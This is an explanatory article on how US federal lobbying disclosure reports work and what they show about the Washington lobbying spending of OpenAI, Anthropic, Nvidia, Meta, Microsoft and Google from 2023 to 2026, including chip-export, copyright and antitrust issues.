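# Federal lobbying reports of AI companies in the United States, 2023 to 2026

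## What a federal lobbying report discloses

Lobbying is the attempt to influence lawmakers and government officials on behalf of an employer or a paying client. It is legal in the United States, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires people who are paid to lobby at the federal level to register with Congress and report their work publicly. Congress amended the act in 2007 to require quarterly reports, raise the civil penalties and add criminal ones, according to *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), an annual review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

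OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Google all file under this law, and their filings are the starting point for finding out what AI companies spend on lobbying in Washington. The two main forms are the LD-1, which registers a new lobbying relationship, and the LD-2, a quarterly report of money, issues, offices contacted and lobbyists. A third form, the LD-203, covers political contributions. On each form the registrant is whoever files, and the client is the organisation that the lobbying is for. A company with lobbyists on its own staff is both. If it also hires a lobbying firm, that firm files separate reports for each of its clients.

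### Who must register, and when

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the filings, and their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains the working rules. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

Registration depends first on whether anyone counts as a lobbyist. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one "lobbying contact" for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered official on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, White House staff and the senior political appointees of federal agencies. Research and planning for a contact count towards the 20 percent, which is about one working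 day a week for an employee whose only client is the employer.

A person has to meet both conditions. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. The first talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The second spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, whatever the client pays it. A chief executive who occasionally travels to Washington to meet officials usually falls outside the definition for the same reason.

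The rules also set spending thresholds. Since January 2025, a company with in-house lobbyists has been exempt if its lobbying expenses are $16,000 a quarter or less, and a lobbying firm has been exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 a quarter or less. The previous thresholds, set in 2021, were $14,000 and $3,000, and the next inflation adjustment is in January 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. These sums are tiny compared with the budgets of large technology companies, so the thresholds matter mostly for small contracts and newcomers.

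A registrant must file the LD-1 within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one lobbying contact or of its employee making a second contact, whichever is earlier. The LD-2 is due 20 days after each quarter ends, on 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January, or on the next business day if the date falls on a weekend or holiday. A firm that starts work for a client on 1 June can therefore wait until mid-July to disclose the relationship.

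### Income, expenses and counting the same money twice

Every LD-2 has two lines for dollar amounts, and the registrant fills in only one. A lobbying firm enters its income from the client on line 12, while a company that lobbies for itself enters its lobbying expenses on line 13.

The company's figure is the broader of the two. It covers pay for everyone who worked on lobbying, including people who do not meet the definition of a lobbyist, as well as overheads, travel and the fees of outside firms. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate state that a company with in-house lobbyists must report "all payments to retained lobby firms or outside entities", even if the firm reports the same money itself. They add that the company's expenses should logically be greater than the fees its outside firm reports.

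A company's reported lobbying expenses include the fees it pays to outside firms, and the firms report the same fees as income, so adding the reports together counts the fees twice. For example, a company that spends $300,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying staff and pays two outside firms $60,000 and $40,000 reports expenses of $400,000. The firms report income of $60,000 and $40,000. A search for the company's name returns all three reports, which add up to $500,000, or $100,000 more than the company spent. Some published totals for AI lobbying appear to contain this error.

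For a company with in-house lobbyists, the right total is the figure on line 13 of its own LD-2, with nothing added. A company without in-house lobbyists files no LD-2 of its own, so the only available total is the sum of the income its lobbying firms report from it.

A total that adds together the spending reported by companies and their trade associations will also count some money twice. A company must ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues goes to lobbying, and must include that share in its own expenses. An association with its own lobbyists reports its lobbying spending too.

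### OpenAI's report for the fourth quarter of 2025

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is a typical LD-2 from a company that lobbies for itself. The registrant is OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and the client line reads "Self". The report covers the fourth quarter of 2025 and was signed on 20 January 2026, the day it was due. Line 13 lists expenses of $890,000.

After the first page, the report has a separate page for each issue code, a three-letter label for a broad subject. The Clerk of the House's list has no code for artificial intelligence, so companies report it under several related codes. OpenAI chose Computer Industry (CPI), Copyright/Patent/Trademark (CPT) and Science/Technology (SCI).

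| Code | Specific issues, as OpenAI worded them | Offices contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" | Senate, House, White House Office | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |
| CPT | "Artificial intelligence, copyright" | Senate, House | Meghan Dorn, Matt Rimkunas |
| SCI | "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy" | Senate, House, White House Office, Departments of Commerce and Labor | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |

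OpenAI's three descriptions of what it lobbied about total nineteen words. The Clerk of the House's *Lobby Registration & Reporting System User Manual* instructs filers to "BE SPECIFIC", to give the number and title of any bill along with the sections that interest them, and to describe other lobbying in detail. Restating the issue code is "insufficient". OpenAI named no bill, rule or executive action, and its entry under the copyright code adds only the words "artificial intelligence" to the subject of the code itself. This does not seem to meet the standard in the guidance, under which a member of the public should be able to learn the specific issue from the form alone. If OpenAI's lobbyists discussed a particular bill that quarter, the company was required to disclose the bill number, but readers cannot tell from the form whether any bill was discussed.

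The form also has no field for the position a company takes. OpenAI's entry would read the same whether the company was pressing for a copyright exception for AI training, resisting a licensing requirement or doing something else.

The report gives one spending total, $890,000, and lists no amounts on its three issue pages. Dividing the total equally among them would be arbitrary, especially since all three pages mention artificial intelligence and two mention copyright. The report also doesn't separate spending on staff from spending on outside firms, and only those firms' own reports name the outside lobbyists.

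A registrant identifies its contacts only by chamber or agency. "Senate" could mean one conversation with a junior aide or fifty meetings with senators, at any time between 1 October and 31 December. The form does not show which lobbyists contacted which offices. OpenAI listed the Department of Labor on the SCI page, but none of the issues on that page has an obvious connection with jobs or workers, so a reader can only guess what the contact was about.

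The column for former government posts is blank beside all four lobbyists' names, but any of them may have worked in government, because a registrant has to disclose such posts only when a lobbyist first appears for a client. The list also omits executives who met officials without qualifying as lobbyists, although the $890,000 should include the cost of their lobbying.

### How exact the dollar figure is

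Line 13 is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. OpenAI's $890,000 therefore means between about $885,000 and $895,000, and rounding can change a full year's total by at most $20,000. This hardly matters for a company of OpenAI's size, but it matters more for small contracts. A firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, while a firm that earns $4,900 only ticks a box for "less than $5,000".

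The accounting method can make a larger difference. A company that lobbies for itself ticks one of three boxes on line 14:

- Method A uses the LDA's own definitions of lobbying and is open to every organisation.
- Method B uses tax-law definitions and is for non-profits that already report their lobbying to the Internal Revenue Service under section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code.
- Method C also uses tax-law definitions. It is for businesses and associations subject to section 162(e), which stops them from deducting lobbying costs from their taxable income.

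The tax definitions of lobbying, unlike the LDA's, include lobbying of state governments and "grass-roots" lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to contact their representatives. A company that chooses Method C may not subtract these costs, so its federal report can include money it spent on lobbying in Sacramento or Albany. But the tax definitions cover fewer executive branch officials, which lowers the total. Two companies with identical federal operations could therefore report different sums. A company must keep to a tax-law method for a whole calendar year but may change afterwards, so a jump from one year to the next may reflect a change of method. Line 14 of the report shows which method the company used.

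### From raw filings to OpenSecrets

Anyone can look up the forms. The House and Senate long ran separate search pages, but a single official site took over the searches after 31 July 2026, according to State and Federal Communications' *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches* (2026). Many people instead get their numbers from OpenSecrets (formerly the Center for Responsive Politics), a non-profit research group that tracks money in American politics. OpenSecrets' *2025 Annual Report* lists 19,500 media citations for the year.

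OpenSecrets starts from the Senate's copy of the filings. It cleans the data and standardises the names of people and organisations to match its campaign donation records, according to *Lobbying Methodology*, an older description by the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group that used the same data. Without that step, "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and any other version of the name an outside firm might type would look like different clients.

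OpenSecrets also merges the government database's separate fields for income and expenses into one field called "Amount". Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, explained the method in a reply to Bach (2025), in *Income vs Expenses*, a thread on the group's open-data forum. A second field marks reports from lobbying firms, and a third lets users filter out records that would count money twice. Adding up the "Amount" column without that filter gives a total that is too high.

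Helena Bach, the researcher who began the thread, also wanted to compare how heavily a company had lobbied on different issues. Auble replied that nobody can calculate an accurate spending total for any issue. The filter removes the double counting, but most reports list several issues, and there is no way to know how much was spent on each.

### How far GAO's checks go

The 2007 amendments also require GAO to check every year how well lobbyists comply. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), which came out on 30 June 2026, rests on a random sample of 101 LD-2 reports. GAO drew them from the 71,497 filed between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025 that showed at least $5,000 in income or expenses. Its staff interviewed each filer and asked for written evidence. From the answers GAO estimated the share of all such reports for which filers could fully document each element:

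| Element of the report | Share with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issue codes | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies contacted | 81% |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

The reports were most accurate on dollar amounts. Only about 2 percent of those with documented amounts were off by $10,000 or more. They were least accurate on former government jobs, which an estimated 22 percent of reports may not have disclosed properly. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, and up to 14 for agencies. Missing paperwork does not prove that a report is wrong, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep any. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

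None of the 101 reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft or Google, or from an outside firm working for one of them, so the results describe federal lobbyists in general. GAO does not list the free-text description of specific issues, the weakest part of OpenAI's form, among the elements it confirmed with filers. The law also does not require GAO to look for people who failed to register, or to determine whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place.

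Enforcement deals mainly with missing reports. Knowingly violating the act can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and violating it knowingly and corruptly can bring up to five years in prison. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, the Clerk and the Secretary referred 12,391 cases of failure to file an LD-2 or an LD-203 to the U.S. Attorney's Office. By December 2025, filers had submitted the missing reports in about 46 percent of those cases. The office pursues the rest by email, letter and telephone. Its officials reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under the act in 2025.

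## OpenAI and Anthropic: from almost nothing to millions a year

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $300,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. In 2025, each spent about $3 million, and Anthropic passed its 2025 total in the first half of 2026.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | about $3 million | $3.1 million |
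| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | within a combined $7.5 million, with Anthropic and Nvidia | within a combined $7.5 million, with OpenAI and Nvidia |

The figures for the first half of 2026 are the most reliable. Anthropic (2026) reported expenses of $1,560,000 in its LD-2 for the first quarter. It used Method A, so the figure excludes state lobbying. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on the federal government, puts OpenAI's spending that quarter at $1.02 million. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported both companies' second-quarter spending.

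Anthropic's total for 2025 comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that OpenAI spent just under $3 million that year, roughly 70 percent more than in 2024, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

The older figures need more caution because they come from PowerMap (2026), a secondary source that seems to have put some numbers under the wrong year. Its 2024 figure for Meta, $26.29 million, is Issue One's figure for 2025. PowerMap's $1.76 million for OpenAI in 2024 holds up, since a 70 percent rise from that amount gives $2.99 million. Its $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024 is at least compatible with the $150,000 and $220,000 that Axios (2024) reported for the second and third quarters. The 2023 figures have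 no such support.

The combined figure of $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026 comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025. But Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gives amounts for that quarter that total only $3.8 million: $920,000 for OpenAI, $1 million for Anthropic and $1.9 million for Nvidia. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to company totals that already included them, which would explain the gap. Its percentages are still decent evidence that spending rose, but the $7.5 million is probably too high, and it can't be used to work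 out either lab's share.

### The first registrations

OpenAI was hiring lobbying firms by late 2023. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the client and took effect on 21 November. The law firm put four lobbyists on the account, including Reginald Babin and Casey Higgins. Babin had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Higgins had advised Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House, on trade.

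OpenAI also registered as an employer of in-house lobbyists. Its House and Senate registrant numbers are both lower than Anthropic's, which suggests that it registered first.

Anthropic's own registration took effect on 19 March 2024, so the $280,000 that PowerMap lists for its federal lobbying in 2023 must be the income of outside firms. A firm's income leaves out whatever the client spent on its own staff, so the early totals for OpenAI and Anthropic may not be strictly comparable.

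OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on lobbying in 2024. It was still ahead in the first quarter of 2025, by $560,000 to $360,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic had overtaken it by the third quarter.

### The outside firms

Two more firms registered to lobby for OpenAI in 2024. Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists one lobbyist, Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator from Minnesota. Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 11 November, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. One of its two lobbyists, Jonathan Hiler, had been director of legislative affairs for Mike Pence, the vice president in Trump's first term. OpenAI was still paying Miller Strategies in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

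Anthropic added two firms at the end of 2025. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists six lobbyists, including Patrick Clifton, a special assistant to Trump from 2017 to 2019. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists four. Every member of Congress named as a former employer on these two forms is or was a Republican.

| Firm | Client as named on the form | Effective date | Issue codes | Specific issues |
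|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akin Gump | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | 21 November 2023 | CPI, CSP, SCI | AI legislation and regulation |
| Hogan Lovells | OpenAI OPCO, LLC | 11 January 2024 | SCI, CPI, CPT | AI research and deployment |
| Miller Strategies | OpenAI | 11 November 2024 | SCI, CPI, CPT, ENG | General issues in AI research and deployment |
| Fierce Government Relations | Anthropic | 1 November 2025 | CPI, ENG | AI Action Plan, AI safety, national security, export controls, energy, permitting, infrastructure |
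| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | Anthropic, PBC | 17 December 2025 | SCI | Safety, development and use of AI |

CSP is the code for consumer issues and ENG is the code for energy. Two of the three OpenAI registrations list the copyright code, CPT, but neither of the Anthropic ones does. Client names also vary between registrations, so a search for "OpenAI OpCo" would miss the one from Miller Strategies.

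Lobbying firms disclose their fees only in the quarterly reports they file after the LD-1. Aquia Group, another of Anthropic's lobbying firms, reported $240,000 over four filings, the latest in January 2026, according to Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying records. If those are its quarterly reports for 2025, Aquia received about 8 percent of the $3.1 million that Anthropic spent that year. Anthropic's total should already include this money.

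Outside firms' reports can also fill in what a client leaves out. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers an engagement by two lobbyists, Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, whose filings name four bills from the Congress of 2023 and 2024:

- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act
- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act
- the CREATE AI Act
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act

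Senator Martin Heinrich sponsored the CREATE AI Act, and Samp had been his senior policy adviser. OpenAI's own form for the fourth quarter of 2025 names no bills, so someone who read only that form might assume that the company's lobbyists never worked on particular legislation.

### What each company lists

The wording of OpenAI's lobbying reports barely changed from one quarter to the next. The Revolving Door Project lists the company's issues for the first quarter of 2026 as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. Axios reported the same subjects for the second quarter.

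The Revolving Door Project also reports that OpenAI backed an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and that the company worked with the White House on it. The order created a voluntary framework under which AI companies can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties after the signing. A reader could not identify any of this from the list of issues.

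Anthropic is much more specific. Its reports name bills, executive orders and rules, and they show how its interests moved:

| Quarter | Issue codes | Bills, orders and rules named | Executive branch offices contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 7 | Four executive orders, the GAIN AI amendment, a chip-export rule | White House, Commerce, Energy, Interior |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2 | SPEED Act, GAIN AI Act, the chip-export rule | White House, Commerce |
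| First, 2026 | 3 | Three numbered bills, the annual defence bills, the federal budget, the chip-export rule | White House |
| Second, 2026 | 7 | Twelve numbered bills, the annual defence bill, the federal budget, the chip-export rule | White House, Commerce, Treasury |

Anthropic listed the Commerce Department's chip-export rule, the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, in all four quarters. The GAIN AI Act also concerns chip exports.

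The first-quarter report for 2026 has a page for the defence code, DEF, which neither of the two previous reports used. The page lists "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. An acceptable use policy is a company's list of what customers may and may not do with its product.

In its second-quarter report, Anthropic added two bills on military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. It also named bills on children's online safety, jobs, chip security and critical infrastructure. The report's main page has 25 entries.

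The extra detail has limits. Anthropic repeats the same list under the computer and science codes, so the number of times a bill appears is a poor measure of how much the company lobbied on it. Many entries also give only a broad topic after the words "Matters related to".

The four reports show Anthropic lobbying Congress and the White House about the Pentagon, and two list Pentagon procurement as an issue, but none lists the Department of Defense among the offices its lobbyists contacted. Anthropic may have left talks with the department to executives and lawyers who do not qualify as lobbyists, or it may have dealt with officials too junior for the contacts to count as lobbying.

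### Copyright

Copyright is probably the most specific subject in OpenAI's reports. Developers train AI models on enormous collections of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. Training involves copying that material, usually without asking the owners.

US law lets people copy copyrighted work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that a model learns patterns from copyrighted works and does not republish them. Many authors and publishers reply that the companies took their work without paying and built products that compete with it.

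Congress can change the law that courts apply. It could write an exception for AI training, require licences or make developers disclose what they trained on. A company with a large library of training data has a lot to gain or lose from any of these.

In a March 2025 submission on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI asked the government to protect American developers' ability to train on copyrighted material under fair use. It argued that Chinese developers would gain the advantage if American ones lost that ability. Legis1, a site that covers legislation, similarly interprets OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 as an effort to present light copyright regulation as a matter of national security. It also connects the lobbying with the NO FAKES Act, a bill on AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses.

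This is a reasonable guess at what OpenAI's lobbyists say in private, but the forms cannot confirm it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has listed copyright as a subject of its lobbying. The word appeared in its report for the fourth quarter of 2025, in a long entry that also covered education and economic impacts, but not in either of its reports for the first half of 2026.

### Anthropic's disputes with the government

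Anthropic's lobbying spending rose steeply in the same months that it was fighting the Trump administration, but the dates only partly support the idea that the fight caused the increase.

The Pentagon dispute reached a crisis in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic and the department disagreed about acceptable uses of the company's models in classified settings, and administration officials called the company "woke", as Axios reported in April. The administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In October its supporters, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, asked the full D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

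The second dispute began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic and its models went offline until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government lifted the controls on the two models, Mythos and Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video summary published with Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

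Anthropic's lobbying spending had already more than quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, before either dispute. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and averaged about $910,000 a quarter for the rest of the year. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that other AI and semiconductor companies also increased their spending in the third quarter. Bloomberg Government listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's increases among the biggest of 2025.

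The increase in the first quarter of 2026 is harder to explain. Anthropic spent about $650,000 more than its quarterly average for the last three quarters of 2025, and its own list of issues shows that its lobbyists spent some of their time on the Pentagon dispute. But Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid had both started work before the new year, so their fees would have raised the total anyway.

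Anthropic's in-house team also grew, from four lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025 to five in the fourth and seven in the first quarter of 2026. One of the newcomers, Benjamin Merkel, had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. Another, Justin Maturo, had worked at the Department of Defense and for several House Democrats. His experience would have been useful in the dispute, though the form does not include Anthropic's reason for hiring him.

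The June export controls can explain even less of the increase. They came less than three weeks before the end of the second quarter, in which Anthropic spent $410,000 more than in the first. The company's second-quarter report lists "Export Controls and Distillation" (distillation means training one model on the outputs of another), but so does its first-quarter report. The phrase could refer to the controls on Anthropic's own models, to chip exports or to both. The Commerce Department is among the offices contacted in the second-quarter report but not the first-quarter one. However, Anthropic's lobbyists had also contacted the department in late 2025.

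OpenAI, which was not a party to either dispute, is a rough comparison. Its spending rose by 35 percent between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, though it had its own problem with the government, which delayed the release of its latest model. Some of Anthropic's growth would probably have happened without the disputes, but they seem to have made it faster.

### Antitrust in the third-quarter reports

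In reports filed in October 2026, AI labs also disclosed lobbying on antitrust, the body of law that protects competition, according to Gold's Semafor article *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The most likely reason is a request described in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down AI development together. Antitrust law restricts competitors from jointly limiting what they produce, so such an agreement would be legally risky without an exemption. The argument for letting the companies coordinate is that a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to the others.

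The Trump administration was unimpressed. "Moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want protection from competitors. A broad exemption could help them make AI safer, but they might also use it to keep smaller rivals out or to delay products that customers want. That risk depends on the exemption's wording, especially whether it covered only agreements about safety.

Antitrust does not appear in Anthropic's second-quarter report, which the company signed on 20 July, or among the issues Axios listed from OpenAI's.

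## Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Google: a new lobbyist and three established ones

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than seven times as much as in 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Google each spent more than Nvidia, but none had a comparable increase. Meta's spending was already high and rose further, while Microsoft's fell slightly.

| Period | Nvidia | Meta | Microsoft | Google |
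|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $640,000 | less than in 2025 | slightly more than in 2025 | less than in 2025 |
| 2025 | $4.9 million | $26.29 million | $9.36 million | $13.10 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million | $7.1 million | about $2.4 million | $2.9 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million | $5.99 million | $2.69 million | $3.57 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than $1.9 million | $5.9 million | less than Meta | less than Meta |

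The annual figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which lists Google under its parent company, Alphabet. Comparable totals for 2023 are missing. The second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which reports that Microsoft's spending rose 13 percent that quarter. That implies Microsoft spent about $2.4 million in the first quarter.

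Nvidia's third-quarter figure is only a lower limit. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 ore, reports that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all set records and together spent nearly $6 million. Nvidia therefore spent more than its previous record of $1.9 million, but no more than about $2.8 million, since the other two also beat their second-quarter totals. The combined figure is well below POGO's $7.5 million, which is another sign that POGO's is too high.

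Microsoft's dip in spending came late in 2025. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying is Relentless*, an analysis for Issue One, Minkin (2025) found that the company spent 2 percent more in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. (Issue One's dollar figures for Microsoft and Alphabet are higher than those in the table.) But in the third quarter Microsoft spent $2 million, down from the $2.5 million Axios (2024) reported for the same quarter of 2024.

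### How Nvidia built up its lobbying

Nvidia lobbied before 2025, but on a much smaller scale. Legis1 counts 44 disclosures from 2015 through the third quarter of 2025, totaling $5.31 million. Of that, $3.46 million came in the first nine months of 2025, nearly twice the total for the previous ten years.

Outside firms did at least some of Nvidia's early lobbying. The Nickles Group took the company on as a client in June 2023. Nvidia's current registration as an employer of in-house lobbyists took effect on 31 March 2025. If the company filed no reports of its own before then, the $640,000 for 2024 consists of outside firms' fees, while the $4.9 million for 2025 also includes staff pay and overheads. Part of the sevenfold rise would then come from counting more kinds of spending.

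Nvidia spent $940,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $620,000 in the second, then tripled its spending to $1.9 million in the third. The change of measure can't explain that increase. Nvidia hired two more firms that summer. The Vogel Group began working for it on 5 August and BGR Group on 14 August, according to U.S. Senate records.

Vogel's registration, on file with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, lists the issue codes for computers (CPI) and trade (TRD), and gives the specific issues as international trade in semiconductors and artificial intelligence. One of Vogel's lobbyists had been deputy chief of staff at the Office of the United States Trade Representative, and another, Stephen Borg, had been chief of staff to a House member.

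Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that a third firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, also disclosed work on semiconductor trade for Nvidia in 2025. Quiver Quantitative, which republishes lobbying disclosures, lists an $80,000 third-quarter report for Nvidia with very similar wording but does not name the firm. That fee would be about 4 percent of what Nvidia spent on lobbying that quarter.

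BGR and Brownstein had both been working for Nvidia since 2025, although *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army* (Scott, 2026) presents them as part of an operation that Nvidia put together quickly before congressional hearings in December 2026. Scott also names Joshua A. Levy, a lawyer who specialises in congressional investigations. Levy's work may never appear in a lobbying report, because the LDA does not count testimony to a committee as a lobbying contact.

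### Chip exports in Nvidia's reports

Most of Nvidia's lobbying disclosures concern export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped sales of advanced AI chips to all but 18 countries. Nvidia publicly opposed the rule and cited it by number in its lobbying report for that quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025).

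By the fourth quarter, the lobbying covered bills as well as rules. Quiver Quantitative reproduces an entry that names the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced processors so that smugglers cannot divert them. The entry also names the annual defence bill, "including S.A. 3505", a Senate amendment, and the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the controls.

Other entries in the same report are much vaguer. One lists artificial intelligence, quantum computing and energy, with a note that no specific legislation was pending. Another lists competition policy and workforce development. Nvidia's total therefore comes closer than Meta's or Google's to measuring a single campaign, but it includes other work too.

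CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a lobbying campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. Some of the campaign ran through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct lobbying. CBS's sources said he also spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

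The $10.5 million is more than twice Nvidia's own total for 2025, but the two figures probably overlap, because Nvidia's expenses include the lobbying share of its association dues. An LD-2 would also show little about how often an executive calls a cabinet secretary.

### The GAIN AI Act

The main fight over chip exports in late 2025 was about the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), supporters tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential.

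Nvidia wanted the measure kept out. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, Nvidia argued that the measure would make American companies less competitive and that there was no evidence that American buyers were failing to get high-end chips on time. At that point Chinese customers could buy only weakened versions of Nvidia's older chips, which American customers had little reason to want.

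Lawmakers who favour stricter limits on China supported the bill, as did some of Nvidia's biggest customers. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill, which would have put them ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue for hardware.

Much of the argument depends on whether chips were scarce. If American companies were waiting for them, sales to China could lengthen the wait, and a right to buy first would help those companies. If they weren't waiting, the act would mostly have slowed Nvidia's foreign sales. Support from Microsoft and Amazon is some evidence that buyers feared a shortage. But both companies stood to gain from anything that held back Chinese competitors, even if chips were plentiful.

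In December 2025, congressional leaders left the act out of the defence bill, and the Trump administration approved sales of some Nvidia AI chips to China. Nvidia got what it wanted, but its reports cannot show how much the lobbying contributed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump several times that year, and the administration had already relaxed the ban on chip sales in July.

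The reports also don't show which side each company was on. Microsoft, which supported the bill, and Nvidia, which opposed it, would both enter it as "H.R. 5885, GAIN AI Act", because the form doesn't include positions. Anthropic named it in two of its 2025 reports, again without a position. Nvidia's fourth-quarter entry doesn't use the bill's name. S.A. 3505 may be the GAIN AI amendment, but a reader would have to look up the number to find out.

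A year later, Nvidia's position in Congress is far weaker. Huang resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, and then returned to the job. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for sales to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Huang made appearances before Congress in the first week of December, including one at the Senate Banking Committee (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

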